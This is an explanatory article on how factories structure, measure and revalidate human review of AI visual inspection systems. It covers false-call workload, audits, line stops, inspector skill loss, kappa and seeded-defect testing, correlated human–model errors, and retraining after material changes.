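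Long runs of false calls may also make operators less accurate. I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, describes panels with three or four defects among hundreds of false alarms and argues that real defects inevitably slip through verification. Kogileru and colleagues expect fewer false flags to lower the risk of missing defects. Neither source measured this effect, but it fits laboratory evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare.

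### A model between the machine and the operator

Some plants try to reduce this workload by having a model dismiss probable false calls before an operator sees them. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, tested the idea on the Siemens records. They wanted a model that would dismiss at least 40% of the false calls and no more than 1% of the real defects.

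The researchers trained models on data from the first half of the period and tested them on a random sample from the same half. Two models met both targets on average, dismissing 80% and 90% of the false calls. The researchers then tested these models on five later periods. One dismissed 5% to 9% of the real defects, and the other 10% to 15%. Both failed in the first of the later periods, so a plant that relied on the random test would have had a problem from the start.

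At a rate of 10%, the Siemens line would let through three or four more defective points a day without anyone at the manual station seeing them. The plant would also lose the operators' verdicts on everything the model dismissed. Pfab and Rothering point out that engineers need those verdicts to monitor the model, even though the model is meant to spare operators from making them.

They suggest sampling as a remedy. If the model dismissed 65% of the false calls, sending a random 10% of dismissed flags to the operator would add about 215 points a day, or 18 minutes of work. At a 10% miss rate, the sample would contain a wrongly dismissed defect about once every three days. That is slow, but without sampling the plant would discover these mistakes only by chance.

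The German X-ray station has the same structure. Inspectors there can overrule the model when it classifies a good piece as defective, but not when it dismisses an alarm that was correct.

### Auditing accepted parts

An auditor checks randomly chosen accepted parts for defects, without flags as a guide. A daily audit of 300 parts removes almost no escapes, since it would include one of the day's 5 only about once a week. The audit is useful for estimating how many defects get through, so the important decision is what to do about the parts that nobody examined.

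A plant should decide in advance how to respond when an audit finds a defect. Rechecking all 9,707 accepted parts would take 13.5 hours at five seconds each, and about one audit in seven finds a defect even when the model is working as usual. After a single find, the plant could reasonably hold the parts made just before and after the defective one and check them for the same fault. A full recheck could wait until the number of defects found that week passes a limit chosen from the audit statistics.

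Inspectors can review the images that software flags and audit a sample of the rest at the same station. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes the inspection of sensors for a particle detector. Software selects suspicious images for an inspector, who can accept or reject the areas it marked or mark new ones. The team also adds 10% of the normal images, to reduce missed defects and because it expected inspectors who saw only suspicious images to approve every marking.

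On the example line, adding 10% of the accepted parts to the review queue would bring it to about 1,260 parts and reduce the share of defective ones from 32% to under 8%. Reviewers could no longer assume that every part in the queue was suspect, but they would see defects less often, which makes defects easier to miss. At a circuit-board station, where only 1% of flagged points are defective, adding accepted points would make little difference to how often reviewers see defects.

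A plant that automates a manual inspection can keep the manual checks as an audit. Before GM introduced its weld system, staff inspected four parts a shift by hand. Four parts are too few to measure a low defect rate, but they would provide some evidence that does not depend on the cameras.

### Supervising with the power to stop the line

A supervisor watches alarms, camera images and running totals, and the line continues unless the supervisor intervenes. This supervision can limit the damage from a fault that affects many parts in a row, such as a broken tool or a camera that has slipped out of position. It does little about isolated errors, because the example line makes about 21 parts a minute over an eight-hour shift, too many for anyone to judge while also watching the charts.

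Stopping the line does not correct the parts that have already passed. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to notice a broken tool, the line makes about 208 more parts. Staff then have to find and hold everything made since the last known good part, so they need records of when each part was made.

Draper argues in Moore's article that manufacturers should never rely on people to supervise an automated system in production, because people become comfortable and miss errors once the system works well enough. Experiments on automation complacency support this concern, although Draper gives no measurements. A total ban seems too strong, because supervision can still catch faults that would ruin hundreds of parts, as long as the plant does not count on it to catch single defects.

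GE Appliances reverses the roles at a plant in LaFayette, Georgia. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) reports that cameras there look for mistakes such as a wrong gasket on an oven. When a camera detects one, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music to call staff, who have to find and fix the problem. Because the line is stopped, a slow response delays production but doesn't let more ovens through. Staff still depend on the cameras to detect mistakes, so an oven with a fault the cameras miss continues down the line.

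Automatic stops are practical only if false alarms are rare. According to the company's vice president of manufacturing, Bill Good, halting one assembly line costs $300 to $500 a minute. If every flag on the example line caused a one-minute stop, each day the line would stand still for almost five hours, and the stops for good parts alone would cost $59,400 to $99,000. If flags occur independently, stopping only after three in a row would cause a false stop about once every four days. The line would still stop quickly when a broken tool caused damage that the model detects.

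### Authority and production pressure

The cost of stopping the line can put pressure on the person who decides whether to stop it. At GE Appliances, Good can see from headquarters which machines are down and why, and now calls plant managers to ask, "Why are you running so poorly?" This data can help a plant find faults faster. But a minute of downtime shows up immediately, while a defective oven that leaves the plant may not show up for months. An employee who is unsure about a part therefore has a reason to let it through, unless managers make clear that they will support a cautious decision.

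NPR quotes only managers, so its story gives no evidence of how the people who respond to the music experience this pressure. EU-OSHA also interviewed operators and works councillors for its X-ray case study. Workers reported having more time for other tasks, and interviewees described less screen time, more frequent breaks and fewer errors. They also said that, as the plant digitalised, some workers found the constant retraining mentally demanding, older employees found it harder to adapt, and some feared for their jobs. The agency anonymised the interviews and often combined them, so readers cannot always tell whether a worker or a manager made a statement. The reported fall in errors is based on these interviews rather than on measurement.

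Inspectors at the plant confirm or dismiss the model's assessment of a workpiece, but only trained specialists may change the software. This prevents an inspector with a long queue from making the model less sensitive, but it also means that an inspector who notices a pattern of mistakes needs a quick way to reach a specialist. Use of the system became mandatory once it was fully in operation. Operators attend the safety checks on a new system and can veto it. They learn of major changes beforehand, but of basic software updates only afterwards.

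For safety problems, the plant requires workers to report directly to a manager, who informs everyone involved. Quality problems need a similar route. On the example line, it could look like this:

- A reviewer who is unsure about a part puts it on hold, and a second inspector examines it with a better instrument. The line keeps running.
- A reviewer who finds three parts with the same defect within an hour calls the shift leader, and either of them may stop the line.
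- A reviewer who repeatedly overrules the model for the same reason reports it to the engineer responsible, who decides whether to change the threshold or retrain the model.
- Only someone who is not responsible for the day's output may restart the line after a quality stop or release the held parts.

The hold option matters most in daily work because it lets a reviewer be cautious without spending $300 a minute. Under the last rule, the person with the strongest reason to hurry does not decide whether to restart, but this requires someone else with the authority to restart on every shift, including nights.

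Records help show whether the review process works. Oppermann and colleagues suggest plotting users' corrections on a timeline next to alarms and other events, though they have not yet tested this design in a plant. A cluster of corrections after a material change might point to a failing model, while a shift with no corrections might mean the reviewer has stopped checking.

### Rotation and loss of skill

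Moving people between tasks limits how long each person has to concentrate. Several people could share the Siemens station's 4.6 hours of daily verification, working about nine half-hour stints in total between other jobs. The example line's 24 minutes of flag review would fit into one stint, but flags arrive throughout the day, so a plant would have to collect them in batches or interrupt someone about once every 100 seconds.

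Rotation can also keep people in practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that pays to maintain its staff's ability to find errors without an automated checker. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation invests less in skill. In their numerical example, detection is 86.8% with a weaker checker and 99.3% with a more informative one. But when the checker first fails, staff who had used the more informative one find only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for staff who had used the weaker one.

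These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts for a factory. The best real-world evidence that Gan and Gan cite comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI, before and after clinics introduced an AI aid for other procedures. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or the doctors' effort could also have contributed.

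A plant has to start training inspectors before the camera fails. Suppose inspectors lose 10% of their skill each quarter without practice, and new training takes four quarters to have an effect. Their skill will fall by 10% three times before the training helps, so the plant has to start with 1/0.9³, or 1.37 times, the skill it needs. Until the training takes effect, inspectors could reject parts more readily. In Gan and Gan's example, allowing false alarms to rise from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of the failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

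Some industries set a minimum amount of practice. A licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter to keep active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. US airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. A factory could similarly require every inspector to spend a set number of hours each quarter judging parts without seeing the model's output.

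Audits of accepted parts could provide some of those hours at no extra cost. But an inspector who examined 300 parts a day on the example line would see a defect only about once a week, which is too little practice at recognising defects, so the plant would have to add known defective parts to the sample.

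## Measuring whether human review works

A plant can measure how well its inspectors find defects the same way it checks a gauge, by presenting parts whose actual condition it knows. It can't take the error rate from published research because inspection tasks differ too much. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (Drury and colleagues, 2017) puts the rate at about one in 1,000 for very simple accept-or-reject decisions and at 20% to 30% for most inspection work.

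### Attribute agreement analysis

The usual test is an attribute agreement analysis. An attribute is a property that people sort into categories, such as good and bad, instead of measuring it on a scale. A typical study goes like this:

1. Engineers choose about 50 parts, some good, some bad and some close to the limit.
2. They establish the ground truth for each part with a more reliable method, such as a precise measuring machine.
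3. Three reviewers judge every part in random order, without seeing the answers or one another's verdicts.
4. The reviewers judge all the parts twice more, in a new order each time.
5. Engineers compare each reviewer's verdicts with that person's earlier ones, with the other reviewers' and with the ground truth.

Each comparison points to a different problem. Reviewers who contradict their own earlier verdicts may be working with poor lighting or a vague standard. If they are consistent but disagree with one another, they are probably applying different standards. They may also all agree and still be wrong, for example because the same trainer taught them that a certain crack is a mould mark, and only comparing their verdicts with the ground truth can reveal that.

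Each reviewer's results matter as well as the average. BINDT's *Programme for the Assessment of NDT in Industry* describes British trials of manual ultrasonic testing. The first trial led to recommendations on training, inspection aids and procedures. A second trial was meant to measure how much these recommendations helped, but the differences between operators were large enough to hide any benefit.

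The choice of parts can change the result just as much. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) gives preliminary results for inspectors of metal foil tabs, whose accuracy ranged from about 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. A plant testing such inspectors could get almost any score by choosing which defects to include, and everyone will pass if it includes only obvious ones. It should therefore report results separately for each type of defect.

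### Cohen's kappa

Engineers often summarise these comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 parts:

| | Actually good | Actually bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passes | 85 | 4 | 89 |
| Reviewer rejects | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The reviewer is right about 93 parts, so the observed agreement *p*ₒ is 0.93. Much of this would happen by chance, because most parts are good and the reviewer passes most parts. Banerjee et al. (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, explain that the expected agreement *p*ₑ assumes two independent judges who each keep their own rate of rejection. Here,

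*p*ₑ = 0.89 × 0.88 + 0.11 × 0.12 = 0.796

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.93 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796) ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.75 are good and values below 0.40 are poor. This reviewer looks tolerable by that rule, despite passing a third of the bad parts (4 of 12). With so few bad parts in the study, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%.

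Kappa hides this partly because it weights both kinds of error equally. If one reviewer passed 7 of 15 bad parts and rejected no good ones, and another rejected 7 good parts and passed no bad ones, both could have a kappa of 0.66. The first would be far more dangerous on a line where an escape costs 100 times as much as a false reject.

Kappa also depends on how common defects are. If the reviewer in the table kept the same two error rates on a line where 1% of parts are bad, agreement would rise to 96% and kappa would fall to 0.25. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar gap between agreement and kappa among scientists who judged comments from peer reviews. Pairs of scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether human reviewers' comments were correct, but their kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure that is less sensitive to imbalance,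 was 0.81. AC1 would not help the plant, though, because the reviewer in the table would score 0.91 while still passing a third of the bad parts.

A plant should report the miss rate and the false-reject rate separately and use kappa mainly to compare reviewers on the same set of parts. A 2017 guide from ASTM, a standards organisation, makes the escape rate the primary criterion for validating inspectors and requires it to be at or below a preset limit.

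The false-reject rate matters too, because inspectors can catch more defects by rejecting more parts. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports a study in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons industry judged 140 parts. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. At that rate, reviewers of the example line's whole output would reject about 3,500 good parts a day.

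Agreement studies can lead to quick improvements when the problem is an unclear standard. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a set of test problems for AI agents, includes a case based on an electronics line whose inspectors had a kappa of 0.44. After the team rewrote the criteria for accepting boards, kappa rose to 1.00 in a second study. Because the answer key was set by agreement, the perfect score shows that inspectors applied the new criteria consistently, but not that the criteria catch every board that will fail in use.

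### Seeded defects

Reviewers in an agreement study know it is a test, and they see far more defects than usual. A plant can use seeded defects to measure how reviewers perform during normal work. It puts a known bad part or image into the flow without telling the reviewer, and records whether the reviewer finds it.

Airports have used this method on a large scale for years. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals whether the threat was a test. Many countries require such systems, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces its principles to psychologist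 Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitor radar or inspect industrial products.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that screeners' scores on inserted threats reflect their ability to find real ones. The study analysed about 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of those items. Those who had found more of the inserted images also did better in the covert tests. A score one standard deviation higher on the inserted images went with almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item.

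The study also shows how many tests a fair score needs. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has

reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. By the formula, 200 images would raise it to 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

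On the example line, an auditor who examines 300 accepted parts a day could receive six seeded defects among them, so reaching 100 seeded defects would take 17 working days. The auditor's result on any single day would mostly reflect chance.

With enough results, a plant can see when inspectors' performance drops. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study of airport screeners under high workload. Detection of inserted threats fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. A factory could use the same kind of data to decide how often inspectors should change tasks.

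### How seeded defects can mislead

Seeded defects are often easier to find than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 inserted threats from a real airport. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without this flaw. The choice of bag had a larger effect, with a detection rate about 10 percentage points lower when they left out the simplest, least cluttered bags.

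A factory can make the same mistakes when it seeds defective parts to test its reviewers. A seeded housing may have an old date code or dust from storage, and the factory may choose big scratches because they are easy to collect.

Reviewers may also come to recognise the test items. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the detection rate for inserted threats rose over the four years, although it replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Screeners may have become more skilled or may have remembered the images, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. As most scores approached the maximum, screeners also became harder to tell apart, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 to 189. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate nears 90%.

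With immediate feedback, a screener who raises an alarm and learns that it was not a test may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. An inspector who rejects a suspicious part and sees the message "not a test part" could make the same mistake, so the software should prompt the inspector for a second look instead.

Seeding also makes defects more common and therefore easier to find. Six seeded defects in the daily audit would raise the share of defective parts from one in 2,000 to about 2%, so the auditor's score would measure performance at that higher rate. This is harmless if the plant seeds defects every day, and it may even keep the auditor alert. But if the plant seeds them for only one week each quarter, the score will probably overstate the share of defects the auditor catches in the other twelve weeks.

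The evidence that seeding improves detection is weaker than the evidence that it measures detection. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without inserted threats. In the laboratory, short periods with many targets helped people find rare ones, which gives some support, but those periods also increased false alarms. The airport system could not measure false alarms, so a screener could have scored 100% by stopping every bag. A factory can measure them by seeding known good parts too.

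### Challenge parts for automated stations

Operators test automated stations in a similar way. At the start of a shift, after a changeover or after maintenance, they run challenge parts, which are known to be good or bad, through the machine. Every part has to end up in the right bin. This tests the whole chain, including the lamp, the camera, the model and the arm that pushes rejected parts off the belt. If a bad part gets through, the plant has to hold everything made since the last successful test. With a test every two hours, that would be up to 2,500 parts on the example line.

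Challenge parts are good at revealing a broken station but poor at revealing a small drop in performance. If a station rejects all of ten different bad parts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. A US military specification, *MIL-DTL-0045585E (AR)*, normally allows inspection equipment to accept no more than one in 500 of the defective parts it inspects. Showing with 95% confidence that a station meets this limit would take about 1,500 defective parts and no misses, by the clean-test formula.

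If engineers include images of challenge parts in the training data, the model may also learn to reject those particular parts and still miss similar defects on others. Handling can enlarge a scratch until it is too easy to detect. Staff also need to mark and count the parts, because a seeded defect that nobody retrieves becomes a real escape. Where people judge only images, software can avoid that risk by inserting a stored image instead of a physical part.

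### What override records show

Seeding takes effort, whereas most review software already records how often people overrule the model. This number is tempting to use as a measure of review, but its meaning depends on whether the model was right:

| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer followed it | Correct decision | Error that the reviewer let through |
| Reviewer overruled it | Error that the reviewer added | Error that the reviewer corrected |

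If the model is wrong a share *w* of the time, and the reviewer overrules a share *c* of its wrong outputs and *u* of its right ones, then

override rate = *wc* + (1 − *w*)*u*

The override rate, like the flag count, is a single number and cannot determine three unknowns. Suppose two people each review 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrules 20, an override rate of 2%. The first corrects 18 errors and adds 2, leaving 4 wrong decisions. The second corrects 2 and adds 18, leaving 36, compared with 20 if no one had reviewed the outputs.

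A low override rate can mean that the model is rarely wrong, that the reviewer has good judgement, or that the reviewer has stopped checking. In the Siemens experiment, workers who saw heatmaps overruled the model less often than those who saw only a score, and made fewer errors. But the AutoCAMS students who failed by accepting a wrong diagnosis also overruled less often than those who rejected it.

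The normal override rate also depends on which outputs a person reviews. On the example line, a perfect reviewer would overrule 198 of the 293 flags, or 68%, but only 5 of the 9,707 acceptances. A 5% override rate would be suspiciously low for the flags and far too high for the acceptances.

To fill in the four cases, the plant has to find out which outputs were correct, both among those the reviewer overruled and among those the reviewer followed. It could re-examine all 20 overruled outputs and a random sample of 300 of the 980 that the reviewer followed. The random sample would contain between five and six wrong outputs on average for the second reviewer, compared with fewer than one for the first. Checking only the overruled outputs would show the errors each reviewer added but none of those they let through. A draft EU rule for drug makers would require some plants to monitor their reviewers'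 performance.

Reviewers can wrongly accept and wrongly reject automated results in the same task. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) had participants evaluate inspection data with an automated aid. They accepted some of its errors and rejected some of its correct information, so they measured defects less reliably than the aid did. Bertović attributes the accepted errors partly to less checking, but thinks participants may have rejected correct information because they misunderstood the task. More training on the task might fix the wrongful rejections without helping people catch the aid's errors.

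### Errors that the model and the reviewer share

Even accurate error rates for the model and the reviewer are not enough to calculate how many defects will get past both, because the parts the model misses may also be harder for a person to catch. Suppose the example plant has someone review every part that the model accepts, and the model misses 5 of the day's 100 defective parts. If those 5 are no harder for a person than other defective parts, a reviewer who misses 18% of defects would be expected to miss 0.9 of them a day.

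They may well be harder, because a faint crack is difficult for both. Suppose 80 of the day's defects are obvious and 20 are faint:

| | Obvious | Faint | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed by the model | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 4% | 74% | 18% |
| Missed by both | 0.04 | 2.96 | 3 |

The reviewer still misses 18% of all defects, but 60% of those the model has accepted. Three defective parts escape each day, more than three times as many as the simple calculation predicts.

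In general, if *m* and *h* are the probabilities that the model and the human miss a given defective part, then

share missed by both = (average *m*) × (average *h*) + cov(*m*, *h*)

where the covariance, cov(*m*, *h*), is positive if parts that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In the table, it adds 0.021 to the 0.009 expected from independent errors. The covariance could also be negative, for example if the reviewer can feel burrs that the camera cannot see. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled correlated failures of this kind for people who use software to look for cancer in X-rays.

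Difficult parts are one cause. Another may be that a reviewer who sees the model's verdict searches less thoroughly, or that a model trained on inspectors' labels learns to overlook what they overlook. A report on missed flaws in power plants by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concludes that too much reliance on earlier reports appears to have contributed to one case, at the Palisades plant. It suggests having two people read the data independently.

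A second check does not always make inspectors careless. Bertović found that inspectors who expected someone to check their work tried just as hard as those working alone, and that checkers who believed the first inspector was more experienced did better. Choosing the right parts for a second check may be harder. In a system that See tested, a second inspector re-examined parts that the first had been unsure about, but this was not an effective way to improve accuracy. The second inspector would never have seen parts that the first had misjudged with confidence.

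More studies have measured shared errors on general images than on industrial ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) measures error consistency by applying kappa to whether a person and a model each classify the same image correctly. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image classifiers on distorted pictures, error consistency between humans and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

Such low values can be falsely reassuring. The reviewer and model in the table have an error consistency of 0.20, but it would be only 0.39 even if the reviewer missed every part that the model missed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that the measure cannot be high when two classifiers differ greatly in accuracy. The share of the model's misses that the reviewer also misses is more useful to a plant.

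There is little direct evidence on that share in factories. The model in the Siemens experiment missed only two defective boards, too few to estimate the share. The chocolate experiments used a simulated AI, so they cannot show whether a real model would fail on the same moulds as a person.

A plant can measure the share of its model's missed defects that reviewers also miss by seeding the parts they review with such defects. Audits would supply about one a week on the example line. Engineers could collect them faster by running the model on 400 known defective parts kept out of training. At a 5% miss rate, this would yield about 20 missed defects. Reviewers could judge half of these with the model's verdict shown and half without it, which would give a first idea of how much the verdict influences them. If reviewers missed 12 of the 20, the true share would probably be between 36% and 81%,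 enough to rule out the 18% the plant would have assumed.

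## Revalidating when products, materials or machines change

A model's or reviewer's error rate applies to the parts, materials and machines in use when the plant measured it. Revalidation means testing the model and its human review again after any of these change, before relying on them to the same extent.

How much of the validation to repeat depends on the change. New cardboard for the shipping boxes does not affect what the camera records. A replacement lamp of the same type may need only a run of challenge parts. A new resin can change the look of good housings and the way housings crack, so it calls for the full validation cycle.

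### The cycle

One workable division of responsibility looks like this:

| Step | Who decides | On what measure |
|---|---|---|
| Declare or detect the change | Purchasing, maintenance or engineering declares planned changes; a quality engineer rules on alarms and reports from the line | A written list of changes that always count; drift alarms, audit results and clusters of corrections |
| Judge the old evidence | Quality engineer and process engineer | Whether the model's last test included parts like the new ones |
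| Fall back | Quality manager | Full review if reviewers can see the likely new defects, otherwise a slower manual method |
| Collect examples | Quality engineer | Number of defective parts with ground truth, for each type of defect |
| Run the model silently | Inspectors decide on every part, without seeing the model's verdicts | A complete record of both sets of verdicts |
| Compare | Quality engineer | Misses and false rejects on new parts; newly broken cases on old ones |
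| Release | Quality manager, who is not responsible for the day's output | Limits written down before the comparison |
| Reduce review | Quality engineer | Recent audit results, under fixed rules |

Planned changes are the easiest to catch because someone in the plant already knows about them. Drug makers must also follow formal change-control rules. A detector of unfamiliar data can help catch unplanned changes. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) describes an arc-welding model for which such a detector is used to determine when to collect labels and update. The model kept its performance through large shifts while needing few labels.

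Engineers can judge the old evidence by checking how the model handles similar changes. For example, they can train it on housings made before last year's resin change and test it on those made after. Even small differences can matter. In the gearbox study by Bauer and colleagues, testing on the other side of the same gear teeth was harder than testing on a random split.

Confidence scores can show which new parts to label first, if they remain meaningful after the change. Bauer, Trattnig and Vieltorf (2025), in *Handling data drift in deep learning-based quality monitoring*, tested this on friction stir welds, which join metal with a rotating tool that softens and mixes it. They built two datasets with realistic drift and combined three types of network with three training techniques for improving confidence scores. The scores from well-calibrated models were better at identifying wrong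 predictions. Transformers, one of the network types, and a technique that averages a network's weights during training also handled drift better. A plant should therefore compare candidate models on the reliability of their confidence scores as well as their accuracy.

Plants that make many products in small batches cannot practically run the full cycle for each one. *A continual active learning approach to adapt neural networks to distribution shifts* (Bauer, Trattnig and colleagues, 2025) singles out this kind of production as especially prone to shifts. Such a plant could group products that share a material, a finish and a set of likely defects, and run the full cycle once per group.

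### Rules for tightening and relaxing inspection

The last step has a long history in acceptance sampling, where a customer inspects a random sample from each delivered lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the main rules to the US military in the Second World War. The international version is ISO 2859-1. As charted in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, inspection starts at a normal level and changes with recent results:

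- Two rejected lots among five or fewer in a row lead to tightened inspection.
- Five accepted lots in a row lead back to normal.
- Five rejected lots during tightened inspection stop the inspection altogether.
- A score of at least 30, which takes ten or more good lots in a row, allows reduced inspection.
- One rejected lot ends reduced inspection.

Trust therefore takes longer to earn than to lose. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the plan for lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a quality limit of 1.5% defective. Inspectors examine 125 items and accept the lot if they find no more than five defects under normal inspection, or three under tightened inspection. Reduced inspection needs only 50 items.

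Switching between plans can give better protection than using either alone. In a simple scheme that Romboski proposed in 1969, inspectors tighten after every rejected lot and return to normal after every accepted one. If *P*_N and *P*_T are the chances of accepting a lot under normal and tightened inspection, the long-run chance is

P(accept) = *P*_T / (1 − *P*_N + *P*_T)

For the plans above, this gives:

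| Chance of accepting a lot | 1.5% defective | 5% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Always normal | 99% | 40% |
| Always tightened | 88% | 12% |
| Switching after each lot | 99% | 17% |

The scheme accepts nearly every good lot, as normal inspection does, and rejects most bad ones without examining more items.

The same rules can work inside a plant, since a "supplier" can be an internal department that passes product from one process to the next, as Vandenbemden notes in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*. The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), is intended for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process. By that logic, a good record on the old resin should not count towards lighter inspection of the new one.

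The 2026 edition also allows some randomly chosen lots from qualified producers to skip inspection. A plant should be cautious about doing the same with parts its model has accepted, because auditing those parts is often its only way to learn about missed defects.

### A resin change in numbers

A limit of 1.5% is far too loose for the example line, where only about 0.05% of accepted parts are defective. The plant can keep the switching rules but choose its own sample sizes.

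Suppose the line changes resin and the new housings crack in a way that looks like harmless mould marks. The plant still has its manual bench from before the cameras, where an inspector takes 15 seconds per housing and finds practically every defect. Checking all 10,000 housings takes about 42 hours of work a day, or five full-time inspectors, and costs 5,000 euros at 0.50 euros a check. If the old model now catches only 70% of defects, relying on it would let through 30 defective housings a day, at a cost of 15,000 euros.

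The quality manager sets two release limits in advance. The model must catch at least 184 of 200 defective housings and wrongly reject no more than 3% of good ones. A model with a true detection rate of 95% would meet the first limit about 98% of the time. A model with a true rate of 90% would meet it about 20% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% almost never would.

| Working days | What decides on each housing | Result | Decision |
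|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Manual bench; old model runs silently | Old model catches 141 of 200 defects | Retrain |
| 3–4 | Manual bench | Engineers train version 2 on old housings and those from days 1–2 | Test on later housings |
| 5–6 | Manual bench; version 2 runs silently | Version 2 catches 189 of 200 and rejects 2% of good housings | Release |
| 7–11 | Version 2; bench audits 2,000 accepted housings a day | 1, 0, 2, 1 and 1 defects | Five passes: move to normal audits |
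| From 12 | Version 2; bench audits 300 a day | No more than two defects a week | Continue |

In days 7 to 11, a day passes if the audit finds no more than three defects. A version that catches 95% of defects would pass any one day about 98% of the time, and one that catches 70% would pass about 14% of the time. A failed day restarts the five-day count, and a second failure within five days sends production back to the bench. These audits are good at exposing a large fall in detection but not a small one, since a version that catches 90% would still pass five days in a row about 43% of the time.

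After ten good weeks, the plant could cut its audits to 100 housings a day and return to 300 after any week with two or more defects. This would save 100 euros a day. But if detection later fell to 70%, the plant would take about a week longer on average to notice, and roughly 125 more defective housings would escape, at a cost of about 62,500 euros. The smaller audit saves money only if detection drops this far less than about once every 625 working days, or two and a half years.

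### Frozen, scheduled and continuous updating

Version 2 in this example is frozen, meaning it stays the same until the plant releases another version, so test results and audits all apply to the same model. However, the model may gradually go out of date before the next release, which can take weeks to months in regulated manufacturing.

Scheduled retraining shortens the wait for an updated model. It worked well in Merck's chemical plant, where every batch provided a new measurement of the finished product. But a schedule also makes it easy to release a new version without checking it closely. If a worn gauge produced wrong labels last week, the next version will be trained on them.

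Some plants instead retrain when an alarm sounds. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) describes the trade-off. A sensitive trigger leads to excessive retraining, with extra labelling and validation work, while a less sensitive one lets errors build up.

A continuously updated model can fit the latest data too closely. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) gives an example from metal 3D printing. The nozzle rises throughout the job, but each update used data from only a small range of heights. At time step 4,871, the drift detector raised an alarm although the researchers had introduced no new disturbance. The printing process had moved beyond the conditions covered by the last update, and the model's predictions had become worse. Another update improved them, but the nozzle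 kept rising, so the same problem could recur.

Continuous updating can also make a model forget older conditions. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), a study of sintering (fusing powdered ore into lumps), describes a common remedy in which the system keeps a queue of past examples and includes them in later training. This helps only if the queue contains examples of the conditions that come back, such as a product the plant makes once a year.

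Most inspection lines are safer with a frozen version of the model, replaced after each important change or at regular intervals. Continuous updating suits processes like the Uddeholm vacuum pump, where the correct answer is known within minutes and an engineer can quickly see an update fail. Even there, the plant should save each version so that it can restore an earlier one.

### Labels that copy the model

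Any update depends on accurate labels, and reviewers who see the model's decision may repeat its mistakes. Suppose the resin plant had relied on ordinary review instead of the bench. The old model misses 30 of the day's 100 defective housings. If reviewers overlook 60% of the defects that the model accepts, they find 12 of those 30. The other 18 enter the training set labeled as good housings, which trains the next version to accept such cracks.

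The same labels also make the old model look better than it is. They record 82 defective housings, of which the model caught 70, so its detection rate appears to be 85% when it is actually 70%. Continuing the same review for more days would not correct this error.

Inspectors should therefore record their own verdict before they see the model's. This prevents copying, but people and the model may still overlook the same faint cracks, so some accepted parts need a more reliable examination. The plant should also record how it obtained each label, so that engineers can remove the affected labels if they later find that reviewers were copying the model.

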